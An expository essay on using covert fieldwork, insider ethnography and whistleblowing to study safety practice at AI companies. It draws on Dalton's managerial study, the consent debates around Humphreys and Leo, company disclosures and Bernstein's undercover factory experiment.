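# Undercover fieldwork, insider ethnography and whistleblowing as ways to study AI companies

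## What these methods are and what interviews and disclosures leave out

AI companies decide mostly out of public view how to test their systems, when to release them and what to do when something goes wrong. Outsiders usually learn about these decisions by reading what the companies publish or talking to people who work there. A researcher can learn more directly by taking a job at a company without revealing the research, or by studying it for months or years as an accepted member. An employee can also disclose what they have seen. Researchers secretly studied factory workers and religious believers long before anyone thought of studying AI companies this way. At AI companies, the important thing to study is safety-relevant practice, meaning what staff actually do that affects the risk from the company's systems, such as testing, release decisions, incident response and the staffing of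 safety work.

Take one question about such practice: has the result of a safety test ever delayed the release of a model?

A published document can give part of an answer. OpenAI wrote that after GPT-4, the model it released in 2023, had finished training, the company spent "more than 6 months working across the organization to make it safer". *What is Safety?* (De, Lima and Zou, 2026) quotes this passage in a study of company documents. The passage gives a duration but doesn't show whether any test result changed the release date, since six months may have been the plan from the start. An employee could explain in an interview that, for instance, a bad result delayed the launch by two weeks. But the employee may have heard the story secondhand, may remember it as tidier than it was, and may have signed a confidentiality agreement. Someone who sat in the launch meetings could record the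 planned date before and after the result came in, and who argued for what. Even that person could miss a call the same evening in which two executives settled the matter for some other reason.

### Three ways of getting inside

*Methodological Pluralism and the Possibilities and Limits of Interviewing* (Lamont and Swidler, 2014) describes classic ethnography as living or working in a place for a long time, mapping its institutions and beliefs, watching how people use them in practice, and asking repeatedly about whatever remains puzzling. Most of this presupposes that people know a researcher is among them.

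In covert participant observation, the researcher takes part in a group while hiding from its members that they are being studied. In insider ethnography, someone who works in an organization, or whom it has let in as a near-member, studies it first-hand over a long period, with or without colleagues' knowledge. In whistleblowing, a current or former member of an organization discloses practices they believe are harmful or unlawful, to someone who might act on the information.

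The methods differ most on informed consent, which is agreement to take part in a study, given freely by someone who knows its purpose and risks.

| | Who enters | Who knows | Who consents | What can come out |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Covert participant observation | A researcher or reporter who joins as an ordinary member | Nobody in the group, or a few gatekeepers | At most the gatekeepers | What the researcher judges safe, often with names and places disguised, subject to any contract signed on joining |
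| Insider ethnography | An employee, or a researcher whom the organization admits | Usually management, sometimes colleagues | Management for the organization; colleagues only if someone tells them | What the terms of access allow, sometimes after the company has read a draft |
| Whistleblowing | Nobody, since the person already belongs | Nobody beforehand, since there is no study | Nobody | What the person hands over and the recipient acts on or prints, within the law and any confidentiality or non-disparagement agreement |

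A non-disparagement agreement is a contract that forbids someone from criticizing a company. University researchers, unlike reporters and whistleblowers, need approval from an ethics board, the committee that reviews research on people (called an institutional review board in the United States).

These methods overlap in practice. An employee who keeps field notes without telling colleagues is doing both insider ethnography and covert observation, and methodologists describe a continuum of consent on which few studies are wholly open or wholly hidden. Whistleblowing differs from the other methods more than the table suggests, because whistleblowers don't set out to describe an organization. They come across something in their work, conclude that it is wrong, and then speak out. Their accounts can be far more specific than any ethnography, with dates and documents, but also far narrower.

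### What people say and what they do

All three methods are demanding, and two of them usually involve deceiving or exposing colleagues. Interviews are easier and more open, so the case for a more intrusive method depends on what interviews leave out.

*Talk Is Cheap* (Jerolmack and Khan, 2014) is the best-known statement of the problem. The two sociologists named the "attitudinal fallacy", the error of inferring how people behave in a situation from what they say about it. Their oldest example dates from the 1930s, when Richard LaPiere traveled around the United States with a young Chinese couple. In 251 visits to hotels, restaurants and campgrounds, only one business turned them away. Six months later LaPiere asked the same proprietors whether they would accept a Chinese guest, and only one said yes. In a newer example, employers said they were more willing to accept people than they were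 in practice. Devah Pager and Lincoln Quillian compared employers' survey answers about hiring a Black man with a criminal record with what happened when such men applied. The survey answers implied a callback rate of 61.7%, but the actual rate was 14.7%.

People's words were worse than their actions in the first case and better in the second, so a reader cannot correct for the gap by discounting everything people say by a standard amount.

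People whose answers don't match their behavior need not be lying. Jerolmack and Khan recount a study of factory workers who overstated how often they went to union meetings. The sociologist who had watched the meetings concluded that the workers were answering a different question, something like how often they pictured themselves going. On this view, what people say and do depends on the situation, and an interview is a different situation from a hiring decision with an actual applicant. A safety researcher asked whether their company would hold back a model that failed a test is in much the same position as the employers in the survey. The researcher answers without a launch date, a rival's announcement or a manager waiting for a decision, all of which may be present at the release meeting.

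Several sociologists replied in defense of interviews. Lamont and Swidler think that whether attitudes match behavior is too narrow a test of a method. Interviews also show how people classify the world and what they think they ought to be, so they can help a researcher learn what a company's staff count as a safety problem. Interviewers can choose whom to compare, while ethnographers are limited to the site that lets them in and the people they meet there. An observer also can't see every part of a situation, such as the family obligations and prison records that Lamont and Swidler mention. At a technology company, a work visa or unvested shares could explain why somebody stayed silent in a meeting. Lamont and Swidler add that research creates an artificial situation in participant observation, just as it does in an interview.

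A second defense of interviews is statistical. Tavory (2020), in *Interviews and Inference*, cites an estimate of 0.52 for the average correlation between what people say they would do and what they do, and calls that fairly high, which it is for social science. But squaring it gives about 0.27, so stated intentions account for roughly a quarter of the variation in conduct. The correlation also varies widely, and Jerolmack and Khan themselves report values as high as 0.85 for voting. Tavory's explanation is that voting resembles answering a question, since both are choices about people and events that are not in the room. Release decisions seem closer to hiring than to voting, so the average probably overstates how well interviews predict them.

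*Reassessing the Problem Response to Jerolmack and Khan* (Cerulo 2014) offered three suggestions for moderating the critique, and Tavory counts it among the articles arguing that interviewers can work around the worst difficulties. For the study of companies, the most useful reply is Tavory's own advice to ask how, who, when and where, but not why. People know, more or less, who they got their first job through. They can also report on paths not taken, such as a job that fell through, which an observer arriving later could not see. Jerolmack and Khan concede much of this, accepting that interviews can help to reconstruct past events and practices that a researcher cannot watch.

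"Did a test ever delay a release?" is a question of this better kind because it is about a past event with a date and a list of people present. Three biases that Tavory describes would still apply. Staff may want their employer to look careful (desirability bias), a tester may overstate the part their own test played (agency bias), and a delay that nearly didn't happen may sound inevitable in the retelling (hindsight bias). A patient interviewer can reduce all three. The harder obstacles in an AI company are that few people were present and that they may not be free to talk. Researchers have published several studies based on interviews with AI ethics staff, and these interviews have the same limits whenever they move from the interviewees' own work to decisions made by their superiors.

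### What companies disclose

Researchers who study published documents don't need to find someone willing to speak, and they have plenty of material. De and colleagues searched the websites of OpenAI, Google and Anthropic for seven words, including "safety", "harm" and "accountability", and took the top 25 relevant results for each company. The 75 documents, which they finished collecting in July 2025, were 38 updates, 28 opinion or perspective pieces and 9 help or research documents. Two of the researchers developed codes together, and one then applied them to all the documents, looking at what the companies discussed and how they phrased it.

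They found that the companies consistently spread responsibility for safety over themselves, users, governments and civil society, but left vague who would answer for a harm once it had happened. The companies described internal committees and testing at length and asked for light regulation, which Anthropic called "surgical". They also presented safety as an endless process that nobody can complete before release. If a company says that it can learn some things only by releasing a model, then a worrying test result can become a reason to release the model gradually and watch it rather than delay it, and outsiders cannot easily tell whether that reason is sincere or an excuse.

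The sample leans toward blog posts and has little of the technical material in which companies report test results, so it is better evidence about corporate language than about testing. De and colleagues acknowledge a larger limitation, which is that they had no internal documents and their analysis mainly captures how companies communicate with outsiders. They recommend ethnographic work with developers inside the companies.

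Raters can learn more than they would from documents alone because they can ask companies for missing information. The *AI Safety Index* (2026) from the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that works on large-scale risks from technology, graded nine companies on 37 indicators. Seven outside experts assigned the grades using evidence up to June 3, 2026. Most of that evidence was public: technical reports on models, research papers, policies, benchmark results, leaders' statements and news reports. The institute also sent the companies a 35-question survey. No company scored above C+.

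In the survey, companies disclosed some facts about their practices. OpenAI said that outside safety testing of its model finished only after a period of broad use inside the company, so the completed results could not have delayed the start of that use, though they may have affected the public release. Google DeepMind acknowledged that the released version of Gemini 3.1 Pro had received minor further training after the version it tested, and that the summary published with the model had not mentioned this. OpenAI also said that it decides which of the outside testers' findings its own reports include, but noted that one tester, METR, had published separately and had changed no conclusions after the company's review.

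These are admissions by the companies, and the Future of Life Institute says that it cannot verify individual claims and has to assume that official reports are truthful. Only five of the nine companies answered the survey, and they took the top five places in the ranking. More careful companies may be more open, but the scoring also partly produced this result, since answering the survey was one of the 37 indicators and reviewers had less to credit when a company didn't answer. Axios reported in *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* that the institute has long campaigned for strong action on catastrophic AI risk and that several of its reviewers share its concerns. Mistral, which came last, objected that the approach penalizes companies that publish their models for others to adapt.

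The index is strongest on formal authority. Its reviewers noted that OpenAI's leadership can override the internal group that advises on safety, and that it is unclear which body at Google DeepMind could halt a deployment without the executives. These findings show who could delay a release, but not whether anyone has. Where the index describes conduct that companies had not disclosed, it credits investigative journalism with an important role, and such reporting often starts with an insider who talks. So even the most systematic outside assessment relies in part on insider accounts, which it might seem to replace.

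### Four checks

An account from inside a company can still be wrong. Four checks help separate what an observer or whistleblower has established from what they have only suggested.

It matters whether the person saw the practice directly. A tester who reports that a manager changed a launch date may have watched it happen or only heard about it at lunch. Motives need separate treatment even when the event is certain. Lamont and Swidler call it naive to believe that observing a situation tells you why people acted as they did. Whistleblowers' accounts often don't separate event from motive, as when someone reports that a team closed because it was inconvenient.

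Corroboration means support from a source that does not depend on the person who made the claim. Two colleagues who heard a story from the same third colleague count as one source. A calendar entry or message from the time is stronger evidence, and so is a company statement that concedes the event but disputes its meaning. Ethnographers have argued for years over how much corroboration they should give readers, because the disguised names that protect the people in a study also stop anyone from checking it. The 2017 book *Interrogating Ethnography* criticized common practices and proposed more rigorous ones. Its author reports in *Parsing Fact and Perception in Ethnography* (Social Science Space, 2021) that an article in sociology's main review journal devoted almost an entire section to answering the book. Colin Jerolmack, who wrote that article with two others, also co-wrote *Talk Is Cheap*,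 which makes the case for watching people.

An observer can also change the behavior they came to study, which researchers call reactivity. Jerolmack and Khan cite Sudhir Venkatesh, who found that much of what residents of a public housing project first told and showed him was performed for his benefit. He saw something else only after a long stay and after attending negotiations where people had too much at stake to perform. Hiding the research removes this distortion, but a hidden researcher can still influence the group by talking, voting and doing a share of the work. Selection effects arise earlier, because only some people speak and only some sites can be entered. Former employees are freer to talk than current ones, people who left angry have more reason to, and staff who thought a release decision was sound rarely contact a reporter about it.

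The last check is whether the finding holds beyond the team and period studied. Jerolmack and Khan admit that ethnography generalizes poorly to people who weren't observed. Compartmentalization in large companies makes this worse, because each member sees only part of what the company knows. Rules also change quickly. The Future of Life Institute found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or dropped earlier pledges to pause development unilaterally if their systems came near set danger limits. An accurate account of how staff understood such a pledge in one year could therefore mislead a reader in the next. How much this matters depends on the claim. A single well-documented case is enough to show that a test result has at some point delayed a release. Showing that test results usually delay releases, or that they no longer do, would take observations from many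 releases, and one observer sees only a few.

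## Melville Dalton's hidden study of managers and the dispute over consent

Melville Dalton's *Men Who Manage* (1959, reissued by Routledge in 2017) is a classic attempt to record what managers do, as opposed to what they say they do. Dalton, a sociologist, worked at two of the companies he studied and kept his research hidden. An insider can evidently learn a great deal this way about rules that exist mainly on paper. But the people in such books never agreed to be in them, and sociologists have argued about that since 1959.

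### How Dalton worked

Dalton studied four sites in a heavily industrialized part of the central United States and gave them false names. The factories were Milo, with about 8,000 workers; Fruhling, with about 20,000; and Attica, with 2,600. Rambeau was a department store with just over 400. Each site belonged to a corporation headquartered elsewhere. In *Reconsidering the Value of Covert Research*, Roulet, Gill and colleagues (2017) describe Dalton's role as administrative assistant. His employment, fieldwork and return visits together lasted more than a decade.

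Dalton's research grew out of his work at Milo and Fruhling, where he kept noticing a gap between the official way of doing things and what people actually did. He also saw that colleagues who favored one approach insulted those who favored the other. He began asking questions about what puzzled him, and once he started getting answers, he used good contacts at Attica and Rambeau to look for similar problems there. At each site he first found out what the issues were and who was involved, then traced how far each recurring problem extended and why it persisted. He drew on official records, union grievance files and people close to him in the firms, whom he called intimates.

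Dalton's *Appendix on Method* lists the troubles he ran into. Some informants went back on their word, he struggled to avoid being taken for a member of any of the groups he was studying, and he learned more than someone in his post was supposed to know. This last problem seriously limits covert work. An interviewer can ask a vice president anything, but an assistant who asks about matters far above their job soon has to explain why. In an AI company that divides knowledge among teams, even a question about another team's model might draw attention.

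### What he found, and why interviews would have missed it

Milo was the easiest site to study and the only one where Dalton could compare the official chart of managers with a second chart that ranked them by their actual influence. The two rankings differed. He also followed a struggle between two branches of the plant, operations and maintenance, which led to a formal control meant to reduce costs and contain the conflict. That control broke down, and the head office later imposed another, which managers covertly adapted. The plant's procedures at that point would have shown a reader that a cost control was in force, but not how managers were working around it.

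Middle and lower managers also evaded the requirements of the company's staff experts, while relations at the top stayed fairly harmonious. Local managers and union officials formed cliques that outwardly deferred to the labor contract but privately made their own arrangements. Managers used company materials and services to reward help that the firm couldn't officially pay for, so they had to work out for themselves where reward ended and theft began. Powerful people could define "ability" in promotions however they wanted.

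Dalton did not treat all this as corruption. He thought large organizations depended on cliques to get things done, and that managers who quietly departed from procedure were as committed to serving their superiors as those who clung to it. So a gap between written procedure and practice is not necessarily a sign of danger. For example, a safety tester might break a rule by skipping a slow approval form to warn the right person sooner.

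Dalton compared his approach with that of *Fortune* magazine's research teams, who had gathered interviews, questionnaires and statistics from a wide range of firms. He borrowed from them repeatedly, but thought that they often didn't get close enough to find covert activities or to learn what those activities meant to the people involved. Part of the reason is that few managers will tell a visitor they are dodging head office. Dalton's remarks on promotion suggest that even an honest, well-informed interviewee can give the wrong answer. He wrote that official accounts of how people rise often hide more than they reveal, and not always on purpose, because a spokesman who knows the policy well may not know what really gets people promoted.

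Tavory's advice to ask who, when and where would help only with events the interviewer already knew about, and Dalton found that the larger part of many problems officially didn't exist.

The study does better on some of the four checks than on others. Dalton saw much of what he described first-hand, and having several sites let him look for the same pattern more than once. But readers can't check any of it because he used false names, and his intimates were not a random sample of managers. He admitted that he had not investigated the problems equally thoroughly at each firm, or even within one firm, and blamed the size of the companies and the limits of working alone. He was also one of the administrators he was describing, and his presence may have affected some of what he saw. The book is good evidence that formal controls can fail without leaving much trace on paper, and it shows in detail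 how this happens, but it is much weaker evidence of how often it happens.

### Deceiving colleagues and spying for the boss

The year *Men Who Manage* came out, Lewis Coser published an opinion piece, "A Question of Professional Ethics," in the *American Sociological Review*. Roulet and colleagues count the dispute it started among the first over covert participant observation. Coser argued that deceiving members of an organization to collect data was wrong, and that researchers who did so could end up spying for senior staff. Sullivan, a sociologist who had co-written a study of a military training program, defended the method that same year, arguing that some institutions were otherwise inaccessible.

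Sullivan's defense answers at most the first objection. If nobody can study an institution openly, that is a reason to consider studying it secretly, but the results could still reach the bosses.

The spying charge doesn't fit Dalton very well, since he chose his own questions and studied the bosses too. It fits better where senior managers let a hidden researcher in, as in Ethan Bernstein's study of a Chinese factory, where three executives knew who the observers were and the workers did not. But a researcher can help the bosses without working for them. Murphy and Dingwall note in *The Ethics of Ethnography* that ethnographers often uncover how people cope with pressure from above, and that publishing this gives the powerful new means of control. Dalton's chapters on evaded rules would have interested senior managers at any company. If a researcher revealed that engineers at an AI company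 were skipping a required test, the company might relax the deadlines that led them to skip it, or fire them.

### Erikson's two rules

Later writers most often cite the objection Kai Erikson made in *A Comment on Disguised Observation in Sociology* (1967). He proposed that sociologists should not misrepresent their identity to enter a private domain for which they are not otherwise eligible, or misrepresent the nature of their research.

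Dalton didn't clearly break either rule. He had worked at two of the firms before the inquiry began, so he didn't need a disguise to enter them. Whether he broke the second rule depends on what he told people who wondered why he was so curious. An AI company employee who started keeping field notes would be in much the same position. A sociologist who applied for a job there to study the company would be a harder case. A qualified sociologist who did the work would be eligible in one sense, but the company probably wouldn't have hired them if it had known their reason for applying.

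Erikson objected to deliberate disguise, but he was not an absolutist. Yanow and Schwartz-Shea (2018), in *Framing "Deception" and "Covertness" in Research*, quote a passage from the same article in which he calls it absurd to insist that sociologists introduce themselves as investigators everywhere they go. He raised the same objection again in the 1990s, against someone who had not hidden his profession.

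Richard Leo, a criminology student, spent two years negotiating permission to watch police detectives question suspects. The detectives knew he was a researcher and distrusted him for it, so he shaved his beard, cut his hair, pretended to hold conservative views and gradually won them over. Erikson replied that if Leo could get access only by lying repeatedly about himself, he should not have done the study. Leo answered that he could not have seen the interrogations otherwise and that whether deception is acceptable depends on its type, context and purpose. American appellate courts and the Supreme Court later cited his work.

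The exchange is relevant to studying AI companies because open researchers face the same temptation to deceive as hidden ones. An ethnographer with a company's formal permission may still feign enthusiasm for its mission to get people to talk.

Leo's study also shows that researchers can't always keep a promise of confidentiality. Roulet and colleagues recount that Leo was called to testify against officers he had observed, and that lawyers compelled him to release his field notes. A researcher with notes on a safety incident could face the same demand, and people studied covertly would have had no chance to weigh that risk before speaking.

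Another common objection is that covert work damages research as a whole. An organization that discovers it was studied secretly may refuse the next researcher, and other organizations may do the same. According to *Covert Research Ethics*, many sociologists and anthropologists who work collaboratively believe that covert studies do incalculable damage to the pact they have built with the people they study. One answer is that researchers have little access to lose at places that already refuse everyone. Some AI companies do, but not all technology companies do, and the ethnographers who now have permission would suffer the consequences of a scandal caused by someone else.

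### Humphreys and the list of names

Textbooks usually illustrate the danger to subjects with Laud Humphreys's *Tearoom Trade* (1970). Humphreys studied men who met for sex in public restrooms, when such sex was illegal. Yanow and Schwartz-Shea describe the work in two phases. He first acted as lookout, warning the men if a police car appeared, and told only about a dozen of them that he was a researcher. Afterwards he wrote down descriptions of the men and their license plate numbers. He posed as a market researcher to get access to car registrations from friendly police officers, and matched the plates to names and addresses. A year later he changed his appearance and visited the men at home as part of a social health survey, without telling them how he had chosen them.

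His doctoral committee had approved the project, and his supervisor had suggested collecting the registrations. Other members of the department learned of it only after it was over. Several asked the university president to rescind his degree, and about half the department left for other universities the following year. The book nevertheless won a major prize from the Society for the Study of Social Problems.

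Humphreys replied to his critics that nobody protects a harassed group by refusing to look at it. Yanow and Schwartz-Shea add that the study helped persuade police departments to stop spending resources on such arrests, and that there is no evidence it harmed anyone it covered. They also point out that a handbook for members of American ethics boards wrongly states that Humphreys revealed his subjects' identities.

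The correction is fair, but the defense is weaker than they make it sound. For a time Humphreys could link named men to a crime, and exposure could have ended their jobs and marriages. He was careful and apparently lucky, but the men had no say in whether to depend on his care or his luck. Murphy and Dingwall borrow the philosopher Alasdair MacIntyre's point that people can be wronged without being harmed, and this seems a clear example.

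The methodological argument is more evenly balanced. The critics Joan Sieber and Martin Tolich accept that Humphreys could not have obtained consent in the restrooms, but think he should have given up the home visits and interviewed more men who knew what he was doing. Yanow and Schwartz-Shea reply that finding more willing men would have taken another year or so, and that approaching each one would also have been risky. They also argue that the home visits let him show how ordinary the men's lives were. Even so, most of the danger came from the second phase, and the first could have gone ahead without it.

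Whether or not Humphreys was right, someone studying a company covertly can learn from this that the most dangerous thing a researcher holds is often the record linking a disguised account to a real person. At an AI company, that might be a list showing which "senior tester" told the researcher about which incident.

### The defenders

Later defenders of covert research mostly argue that critics misplace the line between honest and dishonest research. Paul Spicker (2011), in *Ethical Covert Research*, defines covert research as research that the researcher has not declared to its subjects. Someone who quietly takes notes at a public meeting, for example, is doing covert research but hasn't lied to anybody. Spicker thinks people confuse covert research with deception and so condemn all of it, when their legitimate concern is with the rights of the people studied.

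Yanow and Schwartz-Shea draw a similar distinction, reserving "deception" mainly for studies whose subjects know about the research but have a false picture of it. They concede that a covert researcher who is physically present has to change how they present themselves, which is also a form of deception. The distinction is hard to maintain for long in an office, where a covert researcher may avoid a direct lie for months but then be asked by a colleague why they take so many notes.

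David Calvey of Manchester Metropolitan University draws on his own experience to defend covert research. He spent six months undercover as a bouncer in Manchester, where he witnessed violence and had to go along with the other bouncers' moral code to pass as one of them. In *Don't mention the c word* (2018), which followed his 2017 book on covert research, he argues that critics exaggerate the dangers of such work and idealize informed consent. He also says that few covert studies are purely covert, since many rely on gatekeepers or key informants who know about the research. In his account, covert researchers often regulate their own conduct closely and feel guilty about the work. He wants to keep ethics boards but have them adapt to how messy fieldwork is.

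Roulet and colleagues develop the point about impure cases by classifying studies along two dimensions of consent. Breadth is how many of the people involved know about the study, and depth is how much they know. A study of a state-owned enterprise in Poland sits at the covert end. The researchers stayed hidden because they worried about how employees would react to a strange observer. In John Van Maanen's study of police trainees, the police had consented, but the civilians they dealt with had not. A study can also become more covert over time. Matthew Lauder first approached a xenophobic movement in Canada openly, then feigned conversion to gain its trust.

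The scheme describes consent more accurately than a simple split between open and covert research. It is also useful for studying companies because it shows how often researchers treat permission from a company's leaders as permission from everyone below them. *On the Track of C/overt Research* goes further and calls informed consent an "ethical fiction" that mainly protects researchers from facing the uncertainties of fieldwork. But some degrees of consent are still more acceptable than others. Although nobody can explain a study perfectly to everyone it affects, telling them nothing is much worse than giving an imperfect explanation.

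Most researchers who justify covert work argue that its benefit to society outweighs the harm to the people deceived. Oliver and Eales (2008), in *Research ethics*, develop this case for management research, and warn that the harms include emotional strain on the researcher. Roulet and colleagues give several reasons to doubt the argument. No one can add up all the effects of a study, and the researcher never learns of some of them, as when a manager fires a worker whom the observers caught slacking. The researcher also presumes to know better than the participants what is good for them.

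Kantians object to the lack of consent itself, because they hold that people should never be used merely as means to someone else's ends. Drawing on the philosopher Derek Parfit, Roulet and colleagues suggest that covert research might be justified if the researcher could argue beforehand that the deceived people would agree that its purpose outweighed the deception. They admit that this case is hard to make. At an AI company, it would probably fail for the people whose conduct the researcher most needs to see. Engineers worried about safety might well agree, but a manager who had overruled them to meet a launch date would not.

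Roulet and colleagues suggest situated ethics, which asks researchers to judge each decision in its context and keep revising that judgment as the fieldwork goes on. They say this would have made Humphreys question the repeated visits that were not going to bring new data. The advice is sensible, but it leaves researchers to judge their own conduct, often when they are under the most pressure. The sociologist Alice Goffman, who spent years with a group of young men in Philadelphia, joined one of them in a hunt for a suspected killer. Roulet and colleagues credit her with reflecting a great deal elsewhere in her fieldwork, but she examined this episode only afterwards and did not accept that it was an ethical failure. They too think researchers should get approval from an ethics board first.

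### Whether the powerful are owed less

The argument most relevant to AI companies, which Yanow and Schwartz-Shea make at length, is that powerful organizations deserve less protection than private people. Research ethics rules grew out of scandals in medicine, where the researcher holds the power and the patient needs protection. In much fieldwork, the people being studied hold the power. The detectives, for example, could have thrown Leo out of the interrogation room at any time. People who run institutions may also want to prevent research into the sources of their power, and a strict consent rule lets them block it.

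Canada's research councils accepted part of this argument in their 2010 policy. They said that researchers do not need permission from the governments, corporations or other institutions they critically examine. They also told ethics boards that such research might legitimately harm the interests of people in positions of power, and that there might be a compelling public interest in it.

The argument is persuasive about the organization itself. A company can't feel betrayed, and although it has legitimate secrets, some protected by contract, it has no general right to decide what outsiders may learn about how its products affect them.

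It is also fairly persuasive when applied to the official decisions of a company's leaders. An executive who releases a model despite a bad test result exercises power over many people, and they have a strong claim to know about it. A covert observer may also learn about the executive's marriage or health, which those people have no such claim to know about.

The argument is weakest for ordinary colleagues, whom a covert researcher deceives most. A researcher hired as a junior engineer would seldom meet the chief executive, but would eat lunch with the same few engineers for months, hear their complaints and perhaps become their friend. These colleagues are also easy to identify afterwards. Murphy and Dingwall describe a school study whose author used pseudonyms but concentrated on a department with only four staff, so the head teacher and others could make educated guesses about who had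 done what. The same could happen to members of an AI safety team, since some of these teams are not much larger.

The Canadian policy doesn't remove this difficulty. Yanow and Schwartz-Shea read it as recognizing the value of covert research, but the passages they quote allow research without the organization's permission and don't mention deceiving its employees. Roulet and colleagues cite a 2011 statement in which the same councils ask researchers to be straightforward and avoid deception.

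Dalton's managers also show that the three groups overlap. They had power over thousands of workers but answered to a distant head office, and Dalton describes them as caught between the demands of their associates. The head of a testing team at an AI company would be in a similar position, with the power to drop tests but at risk of being made a scapegoat by executives.

So the argument from power is a good reason to study a company without its permission and to publish what its leaders decided, but deceiving the staff needs a separate justification. A researcher might argue that telling the staff would amount to telling management, that the information was important and unavailable by other means, and that the risk to each colleague was small. The claim about risk will often be the hardest to support.

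### What the professional codes required

Professional associations have disagreed about whether any such justification is possible. The codes below, which Roulet and colleagues compared, date from 1999 to 2010. Associations revise their codes, so a researcher planning a study today would need to check the current versions.

| Code | Did it leave room for concealment? | Main conditions |
| --- | --- | --- |
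| Academy of Management, 2006 | No | Researchers obtain informed consent and document it |
| American Sociological Association, 1999 | On rare occasions | The study is not practicable openly, the risk to participants is no more than minimal, an ethics board or similar body approves, and confidentiality is kept |
| American Psychological Association, 2010 | Yes, for deceptive techniques | The study has significant prospective value and no effective alternative without deception is feasible |

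Roulet and colleagues think these differences help explain why covert studies are rarer in management research than in sociology and psychology. Management scholars are the academics most likely to study how companies make decisions, and their association had the strictest rule. According to Yanow and Schwartz-Shea, the sociologists' association approved its exception only in 1997, nearly four decades after Coser's complaint.

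Even under that exception, a covert study of safety at an AI company would struggle to meet the requirement of minimal risk. The most valuable finding might be that a particular team dropped a test under pressure. If five people attended the meeting where this happened, all five would recognize it in print, and so might their boss. The researcher could protect them by keeping the date, the model and the test vague, but readers would then have little to check.

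## Undercover researchers on a Chinese factory line

Dalton could describe how managers got around formal controls, but he couldn't measure what difference it made. For *The Transparency Paradox*, Bernstein (2012) placed undercover observers on the assembly lines of a phone factory, then ran an experiment to test what they had told him. Readers still have to trust the observers' stories, but they can check the main conclusion against production figures.

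### Three students among 14,000 workers

The factory, which Bernstein gave the pseudonym "PrecisionMobile", was in southern China, employed about 14,000 people, and was the second-largest mobile phone plant in the world. Its managers believed strongly in keeping work visible. The floors were several football fields long with nothing blocking the view, hat colors showed workers' jobs or ranks, and a whiteboard at the end of every line showed the hourly output.

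A member of the company's board arranged access. A foreigner standing by the line would have changed how people worked, so Bernstein recruited three undergraduates who had lived in China until at least age ten. The factory hired them as ordinary operators, and only the general manager, the head of human resources and the head of operations knew who they were. About 6% of line operators left every month, so three newcomers attracted no attention. The students slept in the dormitories, ate in the cafeteria and worked wherever the floor heads put them, for up to twelve hours a day.

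The students had learned how to take field notes, but Bernstein didn't tell them what to look for. During breaks they went to an office on another floor and dictated what they had seen, and he typed it up while they went back to work. In the evenings they went through the transcripts together and could dispute each other's accounts. After eleven working days they had material from about 800 hours of observation. That total must include time off the line, since three people working twelve-hour days would have worked just under 400 hours in that time.

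### What the workers hid

Co-workers soon taught the students two ways to do the same job, a quick way and another for when a manager or customer came into view.

| | With a manager or customer nearby | The rest of the time |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Bar code labels | Operators attached labeled covers one by one, then took each board out again to scan it | They scanned the labels on the roll and stuck them on in batches, which one student thought at least four times as fast |
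| Protective gloves | Everyone wore a full pair | Many wore one glove or cut off the fingertips |
| Staffing | One operator worked at each station | Extra operators helped out; one student counted 17 people at 13 stations |

Junior supervisors helped with the hiding by acting as lookouts. When an important visitor was due, one of them led the extra workers to a rest area until the visitor had gone. The open floor made this easier because operators could spot a manager's hat from far away. Dalton had seen something similar in the 1950s, when managers ordered to make surprise inspections telephoned ahead with the time and route.

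An official visitor would therefore have recorded correct staffing and workers wearing full gloves and following the posted procedures. The whiteboard would have shown 240 units for the hour. According to one student, the man who filled it in wrote 240 every hour without looking at the computer's count, because managers came over to complain if the number missed the target. The suggestion box was empty. The visitor's notes would have been accurate only for the few minutes of the visit. They would also have understated how much the line could produce, since Bernstein noticed that output fell while managers were watching.

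The company paid a flat rate per shift, so operators earned nothing extra by working faster. The students saw no punishment harsher than a warning. When asked why they hid methods that helped the company, operators mostly answered that the people above them didn't know how the work was done and that explaining it took too much effort. A training coordinator who had started on the line nine years earlier said that workers easily found better methods but couldn't prove their value: "We don't have the kind of data they want". Outsiders would also blame a shortcut if something went wrong, even when workers were using it in response to the problem.

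Operators insisted that the shortcuts caused no quality or safety problems, but they were not neutral judges. One shortcut was to inspect two phones at once. When a co-worker tried to teach it to a student, another objected that she was new and might make mistakes, so the workers knew that some shortcuts carried risks.

At the end of the month the students told the workers on their lines who they were. Workers on one line applauded, and on another some laughed because they didn't believe their colleague was at college. Several operators then described the hiding in detail in recorded interviews, so they would talk about it openly once they trusted someone. The undercover weeks may have mattered as much for earning that trust and learning what to ask as for seeing the hiding firsthand.

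### The curtain experiment

Bernstein returned ten months after the first study with two new undercover students. The factory's largest product was now a data card that connected computers to mobile networks. About 16 nearly identical lines made it, each with a day crew and a night crew. Bernstein had planned to make the work more visible, but first he had a curtain hung between an experimental line and its neighbor so that they wouldn't influence each other. An operator told one of the students that the crew would be much more productive with curtains all the way around, and Bernstein decided to test that idea instead.

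He chose two lines at random, so four crews worked behind curtains and 28 without them. The factory had also assigned operators at random when it first staffed the lines. The curtains stayed up for five months, while the factory's computers counted the defect-free units each crew made per hour.

| Average units per hour | Curtained lines, before | Curtained lines, after | Other lines, before | Other lines, after |
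| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| All shifts | 216.0 | 240.0 | 219.1 | 218.2 |
| Day shift | 220.1 | 233.1 | 219.2 | 215.4 |
| Night shift | 211.7 | 246.9 | 218.9 | 220.9 |

Hourly output rose by 24 units on the curtained lines and fell by about one on the others. The two changes differ by 24.9 units, or 11.5% of the curtained lines' earlier rate. Estimates that allow for lasting differences between lines are lower, at about 14.5 to 16.7 units, or 7% to 8%. Bernstein's reported improvement of "as much as 10–15 percent" is therefore at the upper end of his evidence.

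The undercover students could see behind the curtain, and they listed 16 innovations that operators tried in the first week. Workers learned the jobs at neighboring stations so that they could help when one fell behind. The software showed error messages in English, which operators couldn't read, so one supervisor had them copy the messages down and got an engineering manager to translate them. After that, operators could fix simple faults themselves instead of waiting for an engineer. The crews also kept their smoothed figures on the whiteboard outside the curtain and put the real count on screens inside.

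The most obvious rival explanation was the Hawthorne effect, in which people do better because they know someone is studying them. It is named after research at an American factory in the 1920s, though later researchers have questioned whether it happened there. Bernstein could check for it by luck, because the night shift believed the curtains were for something the day shift was doing, a rumor he neither started nor corrected. Yet output rose more at night than during the day. This evidence is weaker than it sounds, because crews swapped shifts about once a month. By late summer both crews on each line had worked days behind the curtain, and could hardly still have thought it was meant for somebody else. Across these swaps, the people who had started on days gained about 23 units an hour and those who had started on nights gained about 25. The lead also lasted for five months, which is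 probably better evidence against a passing burst of enthusiasm.

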